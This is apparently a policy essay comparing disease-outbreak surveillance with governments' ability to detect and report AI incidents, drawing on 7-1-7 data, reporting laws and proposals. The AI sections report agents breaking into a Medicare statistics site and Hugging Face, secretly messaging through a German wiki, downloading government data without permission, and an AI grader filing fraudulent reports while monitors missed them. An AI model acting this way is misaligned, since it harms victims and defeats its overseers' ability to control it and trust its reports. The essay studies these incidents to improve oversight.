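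The practical way to tell whether a state was unable or unwilling to report an outbreak is to look at when the delay occurred. In Guinea and the Congo, most of the delay came before anyone in authority suspected the disease, and the governments announced the outbreaks soon after a laboratory had identified the cause. In China, the more damaging delay came after scientists knew what the disease was. A state cannot withhold information it doesn't have, so the best measure of unwillingness is the time between learning of an outbreak and reporting it.

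Unwillingness only partly explains China's delay. The virus had probably been spreading for some weeks before doctors noticed it, and some officials may have been honestly unsure whether it passed easily between people. In the Congo, three weeks passed between the first worries in April and the alert to WHO, so inability alone doesn't explain that delay.

Concealing an outbreak and failing to detect one need different remedies. A government that conceals an outbreak may respond to pressure, to a promise that other states won't close their borders, or to the knowledge that WHO can act on unofficial reports. None of this would have helped a clinic in Mongbwalu that was treating Ebola patients for malaria. It needed staff who would suspect Ebola, a courier and a suitable test. Wuhan already had excellent laboratories, and better ones would not have made officials publish sooner.

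A third possibility is that a government prefers not to look for outbreaks. If it expects an announcement to bring travel bans, it has a reason to accept the first negative test and to leave surveillance in poor provinces underfunded. To outsiders, this looks the same as being unable to detect an outbreak. The Congo shows little sign of it, having declared Ebola outbreaks many times and announced this one on the day it was confirmed. But the dates alone can't rule it out, because the record doesn't show which tests officials decided not to order.

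### How far three outbreaks can take the argument

Researchers choose cases like these because they ended badly. Nobody investigates a late-noticed cluster that dies out by itself, and the four clusters in BEACON's records would have been forgotten if the Ituri outbreak had not followed. Looking only at disasters makes it seem that every missed signal leads to disaster. It also makes warnings look clearer than they did at the time, when a feverish patient in Mongbwalu was far more likely to have malaria.

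A single outbreak also can't show which cause was decisive. The Congo had a poor test, a war, shrinking aid and overworked clinics all at once. Its previous Ebola outbreak, in Kasaï in 2025, is a partial comparison. The same government and national laboratory dealt with that one in under three months, with 64 cases. But Kasaï is farther from the eastern conflict than Ituri, and its outbreak involved a different virus, so the comparison can't show how much was due to the test.

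It is even harder to know how many lives earlier detection would have saved. If we count the 246 suspected cases as the total at the time of the declaration, more than 98% of the confirmed cases to date came after it, when the outbreak was already public knowledge. Bundibugyo had no licensed vaccine or specific treatment, some health workers went on strike because they had not been paid, and in August contact tracers had not been following 60% to 70% of new patients. In November they were still reaching only about 80% of known contacts, against a target of 95%. Starting with 20 patients in March would have made the response much easier than starting with 246, but most of the same obstacles would have remained.

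## Whether governments notice AI incidents

On 19 June 2026, an AI agent run by OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser. The Australian government apparently did not know about the breach until OpenAI told it by email twelve weeks later.

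Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent, which had been researching medical spending, retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 at most |
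| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the website has a security weakness | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

The 7-1-7 target for outbreaks allows 7 days for detection and 1 day for notification. Here, detection took up to 54 days and notification at least 29. The government then took nine more days to tell the people who would have to act. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

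At first, OpenAI was like a health ministry with poor surveillance. It held the records of what its agent had done but found the breach only when it reviewed "billions" of test and training runs. After 12 August it knew about the breach but had not yet told anyone in Canberra, a delay of the kind that counted against China in 2020. It may have been overwhelmed rather than reluctant. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. Somebody had to work out what had happened to each of them.

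The breach seems to have done little direct harm. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), Albanese said at the time that the government did not believe the agent had reached personal information. Unlike an outbreak, which can double every week, an intrusion that has ended doesn't keep growing. But the weakness in the website stayed open all summer, and three weeks later other OpenAI agents did something much more serious.

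### Who noticed first in other cases

That more serious case was the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the main intrusion to 11 and 12 July, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, so it noticed within five days. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. Its investigators connected the two events the next day, and the company announced its role on 21 July.

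In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had already seen agents leaving messages for each other and using the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not realise how significant this was, and they let the tests resume. A worrying report can evidently get lost inside one company as easily as between a clinic and a ministry. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new internal process for staff to report safety problems, which OpenAI began introducing in September.

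Another group of OpenAI agents used a German wiki as a message board. SiliconANGLE reports that they first managed to write to it on 24 May and that a moderator noticed them in June and started deleting their pages. Visitors from OpenAI's network appeared on 21 June, and the agents stopped the next day. According to Fortune (2026), the outside researchers who investigated the case took this as evidence that OpenAI's staff had discovered the agents and shut them down. OpenAI apparently did not disclose the episode, which became public only when the researchers reported it in September.

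OpenAI said it had historically treated misaligned behaviour, meaning actions its developers did not authorise and would not have wanted, as a research question to write about in publications rather than as a security matter. If that is right, the company saw the event and acted on it, but had no category that would have prompted anyone to report it.

That June, an internal OpenAI model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government statistics website without permission. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not name the government and did not discover or disclose the incident until months later. The model had repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether its actions were ethical. A second AI model grading the work did not consistently flag the behaviour as a problem, so a pass from it, like the negative GeneXpert results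 in Bunia, offered little reassurance.

Other developers have had similar incidents. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN in August and The Indian Express in September.

| Case | Start | First noticed | By whom | When a government was told |
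|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | Developer | 10 September |
| Unnamed government's statistics website (OpenAI) | June | Unknown, but months later | Developer, apparently | Unknown |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | 24 May | June | Wiki moderator | Unknown; public by 7 September |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 July | By 16 July | Hugging Face | Unknown; public on 16 July |
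| Four intrusions during tests (Anthropic) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; public between 30 July and 9 September |
| Intrusions during tests (Meta, Google) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; public by August (Meta) and September (Google) |

No government is known to have noticed any of these incidents first, even though two of them happened on government websites. British government testers did report a separate case involving a Claude model, but they work directly with the models, and most officials do not.

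The two victims that noticed by themselves were quicker than the developer, but this comparison overstates how well victims detect incidents. A victim that notices nothing appears in the table only if the developer finds the incident and discloses it, as happened with Medicare. OpenAI dominates the table partly because it searched its old records and published what it found. This is also surveillance bias, since a developer that never looked would appear to have had fewer incidents.

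OpenAI's later record is somewhat encouraging. Forlini counts 19 incidents on its disclosure page by 16 October. Most dated from May or June and took months to come out, but the latest had happened only ten days earlier. In that one, an AI grader tried to submit fraudulent reports about its findings, so the company noticed fairly quickly that one of its own monitoring tools was misbehaving. The 19 incidents may be consistent with the 100 organisations OpenAI had warned, since one incident can affect many organisations, but it is unclear how many of the 100 were public bodies.

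### What a government would need to notice by itself

A health ministry detects outbreaks through people who see patients. For AI incidents there are four rough equivalents, and Australia had parts of two.

To notice AI incidents, governments most need access to developers' records. A developer can log each website an agent visits, each tool it uses and, for many models, its reasoning as it works. These logs can show that an AI system was responsible and what it was trying to do. The victim's own logs may not show either. Reading developers' logs takes so much work that OpenAI had to use other AI models to search its runs, and it improved those monitors after July with the benefit of hindsight. A government with a legal right to the records but without comparable tools and staff would leave most of them unread.

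Access on the developer's terms is also less useful than it sounds. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI brought in three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research. Fortune reports that OpenAI set the terms of the review, limited it to roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of the company's own systems. The researchers could not have found the German wiki case in that review, because the case had ended in June.

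Governments can monitor their own networks without anyone's permission. Services Australia runs a 24-hour security centre, and Hugging Face's experience suggests that a good team can spot intruding agents within days. But a public statistics site is meant to answer requests from strangers, so an agent's visit may not look unusual. Monitoring also covers only the networks a government runs, so it would not have helped a German wiki or most of the other organisations OpenAI warned.

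Somebody then has to recognise that an AI system was responsible. An analyst who sees an intrusion will naturally suspect a human hacker, just as a nurse who sees a fever suspects malaria. In the wiki case, visits from OpenAI's network helped the researchers make the link, but an agent run by a more careful or less well-known operator may leave no such evidence. Attribution matters more to a government than to a single victim, who has to fix the same weakness whoever exploited it. It lets the government recognise that a dozen unexplained intrusions at different agencies are one event with one cause, and it identifies the company that can switch the agents off.

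The last requirement is a channel through which victims and others can report incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines reporting systems in nine US industries and finds good reasons to have several systems. In one emergency department, staff identified most new incidents, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers reported some that staff had not. An estimated 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. One system supplies most of the reports, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff provide 7% of the reports and add details to another 7%.

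AI probably needs this more than aviation does, because its effects are so varied. Wei and Heim compare AI with pesticides, where farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and several government departments each see part of the harm. They also warn that one channel can rarely serve both learning and punishment, since people who expect a fine are less willing to report their mistakes.

Services Australia did have an email address for security tips from the public. OpenAI's message arrived there at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, and staff found it almost 36 hours later during a "daily sweep" of the inbox. A health ministry that handled cholera reports this way would be failing a basic IHR requirement. But most of the delay came before the email was sent. Of the 92 days before the news reached the Prime Minister's office, up to 54 passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, at least 29 between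 then and the email, and nine inside the government, so perfect handling by the government would have shortened the delay by only about a tenth.

Australia is also a rich country with an AI Safety Institute and professional security staff. In public health, wealth buys laboratories and trained nurses, which usually shorten the delay. For the Medicare breach, the decisive records belonged to a company in another country, so the same money would have helped much less.

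### How well news reports substitute for official ones

A government without access to developers' records can still learn of AI incidents from press reports, which several public databases collect. The best known is the AI Incident Database, to which anyone can submit reports. It contained 1,200 incidents by October 2025.

Raw counts from such a database are hard to interpret. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) separates three things that affect them, which one can write as a product:

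Recorded incidents = amount of use × incidents per unit of use × share of incidents that someone records

If use of a system doubles and journalists become three times as likely to write about each failure, the number of reported incidents rises sixfold even though the system is as dangerous as before. A falling number could mean that systems have become safer or that journalists have lost interest.

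Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check. Companies that test them on California's public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, and the miles they drive once a year. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared these mandatory reports with the AI Incident Database over 85 months. (The dates they give for the comparison, January 2019 to February 2025, cover only 74.)

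They used statistical rules to place each month in one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", based on the level and trend of incidents. They did this once with the database and once with the official reports. If press coverage tracks actual incidents, a month should usually fall in the same phase both times.

The two versions agreed in 15.3% of months. Some agreement happens by luck, so Abraham and colleagues calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

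kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Given how often each phase occurred in the two versions, chance would have produced 9.7% agreement. So kappa is (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062, only slightly better than chance. The monthly counts were barely related either, with a correlation of 0.12, and shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting didn't raise it much.

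The labelling rules guaranteed part of this poor result. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, so the rules labelled those months "no evidenced occurrence". The official series never got that label, because companies reported at least one collision every month, so those 46 months could not match. In the other 39 months, the two versions agreed 13 times, or one month in three, which is better but still poor. It seems fair to count the empty months against the database, because the failure at issue is recording no incident in a month when cars crashed.

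Abraham and colleagues argue that the database is still useful to people who know the industry, who can get more out of it than a formula can. To support this, they read the entries themselves. They identified the arrival of the self-driving company Waymo in 2016 and its competitor Cruise's entry in 2022 and exit in 2023, and two of these dates matched important changes in the official record. Their argument is plausible, but this evidence is much weaker than the kappa, because they already knew the history of self-driving cars and gave no score for how well their reading agreed with the official reports. A fairer test would give the database to experts who hadn't seen the outcome.

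The official figures also include the number of miles driven, which the press cannot supply. The count of incidents in the database was flat between late 2020 and late 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. The fall is not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the cars may not have become safer, but without the mileage nobody could test whether they had. No government has a comparable figure for how many tasks AI agents carry out.

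Self-driving car crashes are probably easy for journalists to find out about, since they happen in public and police and passengers see them. An agent that quietly copies files from a statistics website leaves much less for a reporter to find. The press brought the German wiki case to wide attention, but only after a moderator and a group of researchers had detected it.

### What developers must report, and to whom

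The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, take the alternative approach of making developers report incidents.

| | EU AI Act: most powerful general-purpose models | EU AI Act: high-risk systems | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" | Providers of AI for sensitive uses, such as hiring or medical devices | Developers of frontier models, trained with more than 10^26 computing operations |
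| What | Serious incidents | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents |
| To whom | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The authority in the EU country where the incident happened | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| When | Without undue delay; a voluntary code suggests 2 to 15 days | Within 15 days of becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for major infrastructure failures | Within 15 days of discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
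| Applies from | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Originally 2 August 2026, later postponed | 1 January 2026 |

EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The reporting duty will have little practical effect until then, because it relies on those rules to define which systems are high-risk.

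A "serious incident" under the AI Act is one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. SB 53's "critical safety incidents" are mostly narrower. They include a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over US$1 billion in damage, and a loss of control over a model that results in injury or death. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, if this shows a much greater risk of catastrophe.

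The Medicare breach probably meets neither definition, because nobody was hurt, no infrastructure failed, and OpenAI had not released the model to the public. The Hugging Face break-in is a closer case. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but whether they deceived the company is debatable.

If SB 53 had covered the Medicare breach, its 15-day reporting period would have started by 12 August and ended by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email. But the report would have gone to emergency officials in California, and SB 53 does not require the developer to tell a foreign government. The deadline also would not have shortened the earlier delay of up to 54 days, because the reporting period, like the IHR's 24-hour limit, starts only once somebody knows about the event. A developer that does not look for incidents therefore never misses the deadline.

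Most countries don't require companies to report AI incidents. In July 2025, Wei and Heim found that only the EU and China had adopted mandatory reporting for general-purpose AI. China's 2023 rule requires companies to report "illegal content" to the government and give users a way to report problems, so it is aimed more at what models write than at what agents do. California has since adopted mandatory reporting, New York's law is due to apply from January 2027, and a few other countries, such as Vietnam, have passed AI laws. The United States has no federal reporting rule, and Britain has no rule either. Wei and Heim list only proposals for Brazil and Canada. Australia had no rule when OpenAI's agent visited, though its government intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

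Ordinary data breach laws partly fill the gap, but they usually require the organisation that lost the data to report the breach. Services Australia could not have reported its breach in June because it did not learn about it until September.

### Ten incidents and one set of criteria

A reporting law also needs criteria that pick out the right incidents. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight, borrowing from the AI Act, SB 53 and older systems including the IHR, and tests them on ten incidents. The criteria form a flowchart, much like the one in Annex 2 of the IHR. An official first asks whether AI helped cause the event and whether the event falls within the rules. Some events, such as a model helping someone to build a biological weapon, are escalated straight to the highest level whether or not anyone has been harmed. For the rest, the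 official considers related incidents, the type and severity of the harm, its spread across borders, its reversibility, and whether the event was a near miss.

Each incident ends in one of three ways: escalate it for international coordination, alert others, or discard it.

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored hacking with Claude; sexual deepfakes made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI; psychological harm to chatbot users; two Russian disinformation campaigns |
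| Alert | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in India; military targeting; a failure to warn police about a future school shooter |

The criteria worked well when the event was sudden and severe and an AI system's part in it was clear, as in the hacking campaign, which Anthropic had detected itself. They worked less well elsewhere. Gomez and colleagues trace the failures to two things the criteria depend on, the data that somebody holds and the definitions that officials apply to it. A gap in either leaves officials unable to assess an incident against the criteria.

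The ricin plot is an example of missing data. Nobody had confirmed whether the suspects used AI, so the case failed the first question. If a chatbot had given them useful help, its developer might have been able to see that in its logs, while the police had the suspects but perhaps not the conversation. Gomez and colleagues use the term "detection asymmetry" for situations where only the developer sees the dangerous exchange, only the authorities see the harm, and the developer has the least reason to report. They regard this as an argument for mandatory reporting.

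A more uncomfortable exclusion is the school shooting case, in which OpenAI's systems had flagged a user's violent conversations and the company allegedly did not alert the authorities before he carried out an attack. The criteria exclude this case because the AI did not cause the shooting. That follows from the definition, but it means a framework for AI incidents can leave out a case in which a developer allegedly had information that might have saved lives.

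Definitions also cause trouble when harm builds up gradually. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. OpenAI estimated that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Neither problem is a single event, so a law that applies to one incident at a time would miss both. Gomez and colleagues escalated them by treating many small harms as one large one. But they report that neither case reached the required severity in any single category of harm, because the scale does not describe distress or lost dignity well. The decision to escalate therefore seems to rest more on their judgement than on the written criteria, and another assessor could have decided not to escalate either case.

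They find similar weaknesses in two existing laws, the AI Act and SB 53. Under both, an event usually counts as an incident only after it has caused harm, which is too late for a stolen model or a weapon design. The AI Act's category of fundamental rights breaches is so broad that developers cannot easily search their data for them. SB 53's thresholds are precise, but so high that a breach that distressed 10,000 people would fall below them.

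Gomez and colleagues classified only ten incidents, and they did so themselves using criteria they had written. All ten were already public, so the exercise tests whether officials would recognise an incident that somebody had noticed. It can't measure how many incidents go unnoticed, which was the most serious gap in the 7-1-7 data.

Even with better access to developers, governments would still miss some incidents. Intelligence services, journalists and independent auditors uncovered one of the Russian campaigns, which spread fake news articles made with AI. Gomez and colleagues think that even complete data from every developer would not have revealed it. This is the clearest case among the ten where a state's traditional abilities mattered more than a company's logs, probably because another state ran the campaign and its output was public.

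One proposal for harms that never stop is to copy banks, which expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. A regulator would watch for an unusual rise in, say, the share of users in crisis. As with disease, this requires a decent record of what is normal. Developers currently hold most of that record, publish it in occasional studies, and measure different things. OpenAI counts possible signs of psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts, while Anthropic counts conversations that could leave users less able to think and act for themselves. A regulator therefore could not combine the two counts or tell which company's users were worse off.

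## Who should hold the capacity to detect AI incidents

Governments could rely less on luck and press reports in three ways. Each state could build a minimum capacity to detect AI incidents itself. Developers, who hold the records, could have a legal duty to report incidents to every state their systems affect. Or states could share a regional or international body that detects incidents for all of them. Each has some precedent in the IHR, and each would start from a very uneven distribution of expertise.

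### Which states have an AI institute

Since 2023 several governments have founded AI safety or security institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI models. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members of the institutes' international network: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, the European Union, Kenya, Singapore, Japan, South Korea and Australia. If we count every EU country, the network covers 35 of the UN's 193 members, or 18%. Kenya is the only African member, and no Latin American country belongs. India and China have bodies of their own outside the network.

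| Body | Staff | Budget | Access to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff | £66 million a year | Tests leading models before release, by agreement |
| EU AI Office | Over 125 | Unclear | Can demand documents, inspect and fine |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Unpublished | About US$15 million a year | No power to compel developers |
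| Japan's institute | About 23 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Singapore's institute | Unclear | About S$10 million a year | Unclear |
| India's institute | Unclear | At most about US$2 million in total | Unclear |

The British figures come from UK AISI and the American budget from IFP, a think tank in Washington. Most of the others come from veda.ng, a personal website that relies partly on second-hand reports, so they are less certain. Britain spends five or six times as much as the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. According to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a congressman who sponsors legislation on CAISI thinks it needs close to US$100 million a year.

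These institutes mainly test models, which is different from noticing what a model has done in the world. Australia had an institute when OpenAI's agent entered its Medicare website, but the institute did not hear about the breach until three months later. The number of institutes so probably overstates how many states can detect an AI incident.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mostly by researchers in Beijing, gives a more direct measure. It rates 24 countries using public documents. Only six had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, six for auditing AI activity and detecting anomalies, and seven for notifying other countries of risks. But 16 did well on "continuous monitoring capacity", which is odd, because continuous monitoring is hard without a way to detect anomalies. A likely reason is that a published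 monitoring plan counts as evidence, a weakness the rating would share with SPAR.

Rich countries scored higher overall, but the sample includes only three low- or lower-middle-income countries. It therefore gives little information about the states most likely to lack these capacities.

### A minimum capacity in every state

Supporters of national capacity can argue that a government needs its own way to learn what happens on its territory and to check what a foreign company tells it. Shaffer Shane made this case for Britain in *AI incident reporting*, a paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. He wanted the government to learn of new kinds of harm through proven reporting processes rather than from the news. He proposed that the technology ministry build a team to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, perhaps with a pilot database. Public bodies would start by reporting failures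 in their own AI systems, such as a system wrongly stopping somebody's benefits. This first step costs little and doesn't require a foreign company's permission.

Local staff may also notice things that outsiders miss. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. An institute that tests models only in English would not find those failures. The case for putting surveillance in every district is similar, because the nurses there know what is usual.

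Shaffer Shane's proposal covers one rich country. Extending Annex 1 of the IHR to AI would bind every state to a list of core capacities, with a deadline.

The IHR experience is discouraging for such a list. About four-fifths of states missed a five-year deadline that came with no dedicated money. An AI deadline might also produce a useful record of which states were behind, but it would not fund any staff. If each of the 158 UN members outside the network spent as much as CAISI does, the total would be about US$2.4 billion a year. Staff who became good at the work could also earn far more at a developer.

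But a minimum could be much cheaper than that. Watching government networks and answering urgent messages are ordinary cybersecurity tasks that states need to do anyway because of human hackers. Working out what an AI system did and why is the expensive part, and a small state could leave that to others.

Self-assessment would probably be more misleading for AI incidents than it is for health. A ministry that doesn't monitor its systems finds no intrusions, so it has no reason to give itself a low score. In health, statisticians can later count excess deaths and find what surveillance missed, but an AI agent that copies files and leaves produces nothing similar to count. The standard would also go out of date quickly. WHO has used three different self-assessment forms since 2010, while AI agents have changed so much in a single year that a score from last spring might describe defences against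 much weaker agents.

### A duty on developers to tell every affected state

The case for relying on developers is that they already have the logs, monitoring tools and staff. The cost would fall on companies that profit from the systems, and a country with no AI specialists would get the same warning as a rich one. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), written with Costa Rica's technology minister, calls for clear monitoring and reporting of incidents after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes existing reporting systems for vaccines, aircraft and cyberattacks as models.

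Most existing reporting rules send reports to a regulator in the jurisdiction that made the rule. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) contains 105 records on serious incident reporting, 78 of which mark a provision as absent. A duty to warn every affected state would go further, extending the IHR's notification duty from governments to companies.

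Such a duty achieves nothing when the developer hasn't noticed the incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Many of these were presumably technical faults, which should be easier to detect automatically than an agent doing something its developer never thought to look for. Some harms also occur where no developer can see them. For example, a developer that publishes an open-weight model for anyone to download and run has no logs of how people use their copies.

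The IHR require states to be able to detect health emergencies as well as report them, and a law could place both duties on AI developers for AI incidents. It could require developers to search their records for incidents at fixed intervals and penalise them for failing to search, even if nothing had gone wrong.

States and developers can also have reasons not to report. A state that reports an outbreak risks travel bans, and a developer that reports an incident risks lawsuits and stricter rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that some reporting systems offer confidentiality or limited immunity to people who come forward. These protections would encourage honest reporting, but a report kept confidential between an American developer and an American regulator is useless to a ministry in Ghana. The affected state would have to receive the report even if the public did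 not.

Any government could have the right to ask a developer whether its systems were active at a particular address at a particular time, just as WHO can ask a state to verify an unofficial report. This is another extension of the health rules, and it would help only a government that had already noticed something to ask about.

Another problem is deciding what to report. Gomez and colleagues would escalate some incidents, such as theft of a model or loss of control, before anyone has confirmed harm, much as the IHR require states to report even a single case of smallpox. If their list also included unauthorised entry into a government system, it would have covered the Medicare breach, which probably met neither the EU's nor California's definition.

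Even a diligent developer might warn the wrong country, because an agent's log shows the address of a server, which may be in Ireland although the data belong to a ministry in Kenya. A small state that receives forty such warnings a year also needs someone to read them and identify the three that are urgent.

### A shared body

One argument for pooling detection capacity is that expertise is scarce and incidents cross borders. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* describes how governments reacted when users of xAI's chatbot began producing sexual images of real people. Malaysia and Indonesia banned the chatbot, Britain opened an investigation, and French authorities raided X's offices in Paris. In response, xAI blocked the images only where they were illegal. The article concludes that these governments were willing to act but had no way to act together.

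It proposes that the existing institutes, including China's, form a permanent rapid response network, with binding commitments to exchange data within 24 to 48 hours of a cross-border harm. Governments would also sign agreements to notify each other and to respond at least minimally. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, could follow.

*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* would start with the two governments, each reporting within 48 hours any incident that seriously harmed more than one person, cost over US$200,000 or disrupted critical infrastructure for more than an hour. Reporting would be voluntary, confidential and free of penalties. Those thresholds are far lower than California's, so governments would hear about many more incidents if they took part in good faith. But developers from both countries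 would review the reports, so companies would be judging their own failures.

Neither proposal does much for a state without an institute, which would hear of an incident only if a member chose to tell it. NYU CIC's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) comes closer to helping such states by proposing regional capacity hubs and a voluntary trust fund. The hubs would mainly provide computing power, data and skills. Having them detect incidents too would extend the proposal, following the model of the collaborating laboratories that Annex 1 allows small countries to use.

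Experience in public health suggests that states can share the work of analysis more easily than the work of noticing a problem in the first place. The laboratory in Kinshasa identified Bundibugyo virus once it received samples, but for weeks nobody in Ituri had sent any. A regional AI centre could likewise examine a suspicious log from any member state, but only if someone there had kept the log and thought it suspicious. The centre would depend less on its members if it had access to developers' records, because it could then search for incidents that no member had noticed.

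Ten regional centres with CAISI's budget would cost about US$150 million a year, much less than 158 national institutes. But voluntary contributions can be unreliable, as the Pandemic Fund and WHO's budget show. A levy on developers would provide steadier funding, though it would make the centres dependent on the companies they monitor.

Access to AI models may be harder to get than money. Developers voluntarily let Britain's institute see models before release, but they might refuse the same access to a body whose members include rival governments. The EU can insist on access because companies want to sell there. A group of small economies has less to bargain with, and WHO's experience is discouraging, since it still has no right to inspect a country's disease surveillance.

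Governments may also distrust findings from a body that another country leads. CAISI's tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" abroad, according to NIST, the US standards agency that houses it. NIST (2026) also says that CAISI will advocate for American interests in the institutes' network. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Budd (2026) published a letter about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on advanced models. CAISI did not stop altogether, since veda.ng dates a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to July. The Chinese government could reasonably doubt an American finding about a Chinese model, and the US government would probably doubt a finding from a Chinese-led body.

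Joint External Evaluations (JEEs) offer a partial remedy, because their teams include experts from many countries and organisations. A mixed team that read a developer's logs would be harder to dismiss than one government's institute. But JEE teams negotiate their scores with the host, and a developer that controlled access to its logs could bargain in a similar way.

### One intrusion under each arrangement

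Suppose a foreign developer's agent, assigned to collect land prices, breaks into a ministry's land registry in a country with no AI institute. It copies files for two hours and leaves. The same day, it enters similar systems in two neighbouring countries. The developer finds the intrusions in its records 50 days later, about as long as OpenAI may have taken in the Medicare case. The other times below are invented.

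| | National capacity | Duty on developers | Shared body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who notices first | The ministry's computer staff, on day 5 | The developer, on day 50 | Staff in the two neighbouring countries, on day 5 |
| What they see | A large download to an unknown address | Everything the agent did, and its reasoning | The same address in both countries, once the body compares their reports on day 9 |
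| When the ministry knows of the intrusion | Day 5 | Day 51 | Day 10, after the body tells members to check their logs |
| When it knows an AI agent was responsible | Perhaps never | Day 51 | Day 12, if the developer answers within 48 hours |
| What would defeat it | Nobody reads the alert | The developer never searches | No member notices, and the developer gives no access |

National capacity is fastest here, but the ministry would probably file the case as an ordinary hack, and it could fix the vulnerability in its own system without ever warning its neighbours. Relying on the developer gives the fullest account but leaves the registry open to other intruders for seven weeks. The shared body does well only because the neighbours have somebody monitoring their systems, so this ministry depends on their capacity. The ministry must also have kept its logs to have anything to check on day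 10.

The arrangements would work better together. The ministry notices the download on day 5 and reports it on day 6. The shared body traces the address and asks the developer on day 7, and the developer must answer by day 9. The ministry then learns in nine days what it would otherwise have learned in 51. Each step depends on the one before it, so a ministry that doesn't notice the download still has to wait for the developer.

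If a criminal instead runs the agent from a downloaded open-weight model, no developer has any record of the intrusion, so a legal duty on developers to report it would have no effect. Only the ministry's own staff and the comparison with neighbouring countries could then reveal it.

### Detection capacities and how to measure them

Unlike Annex 1, a list of core capacities for AI incidents could include a performance measure for each capacity from the start. The list below adapts lessons from experience with the health regulations and is not any organisation's standard.

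| Capacity | Measure | Lesson from health |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing intrusions into government systems | Days from entry to first record; share of planted intrusions noticed within 7 days | Capacity scores don't show how fast a country detects outbreaks |
| Receiving warnings at any hour | Hours to answer an unannounced test message | IHR Focal Points must be reachable round the clock |
| Recognising an AI agent's work | Share of planted cases that analysts identify correctly | Low clinical suspicion delays detection |
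| Following up unexplained cases | Share sent to a specialist within 24 hours | A negative test in Bunia reassured officials too much |
| Hearing from the public | Days from a victim's report to an official reply, in each main language | Patients and villagers often see the first signs |
| Obtaining developers' records | Hours from request to usable logs | Laboratories can't test samples that never arrive |
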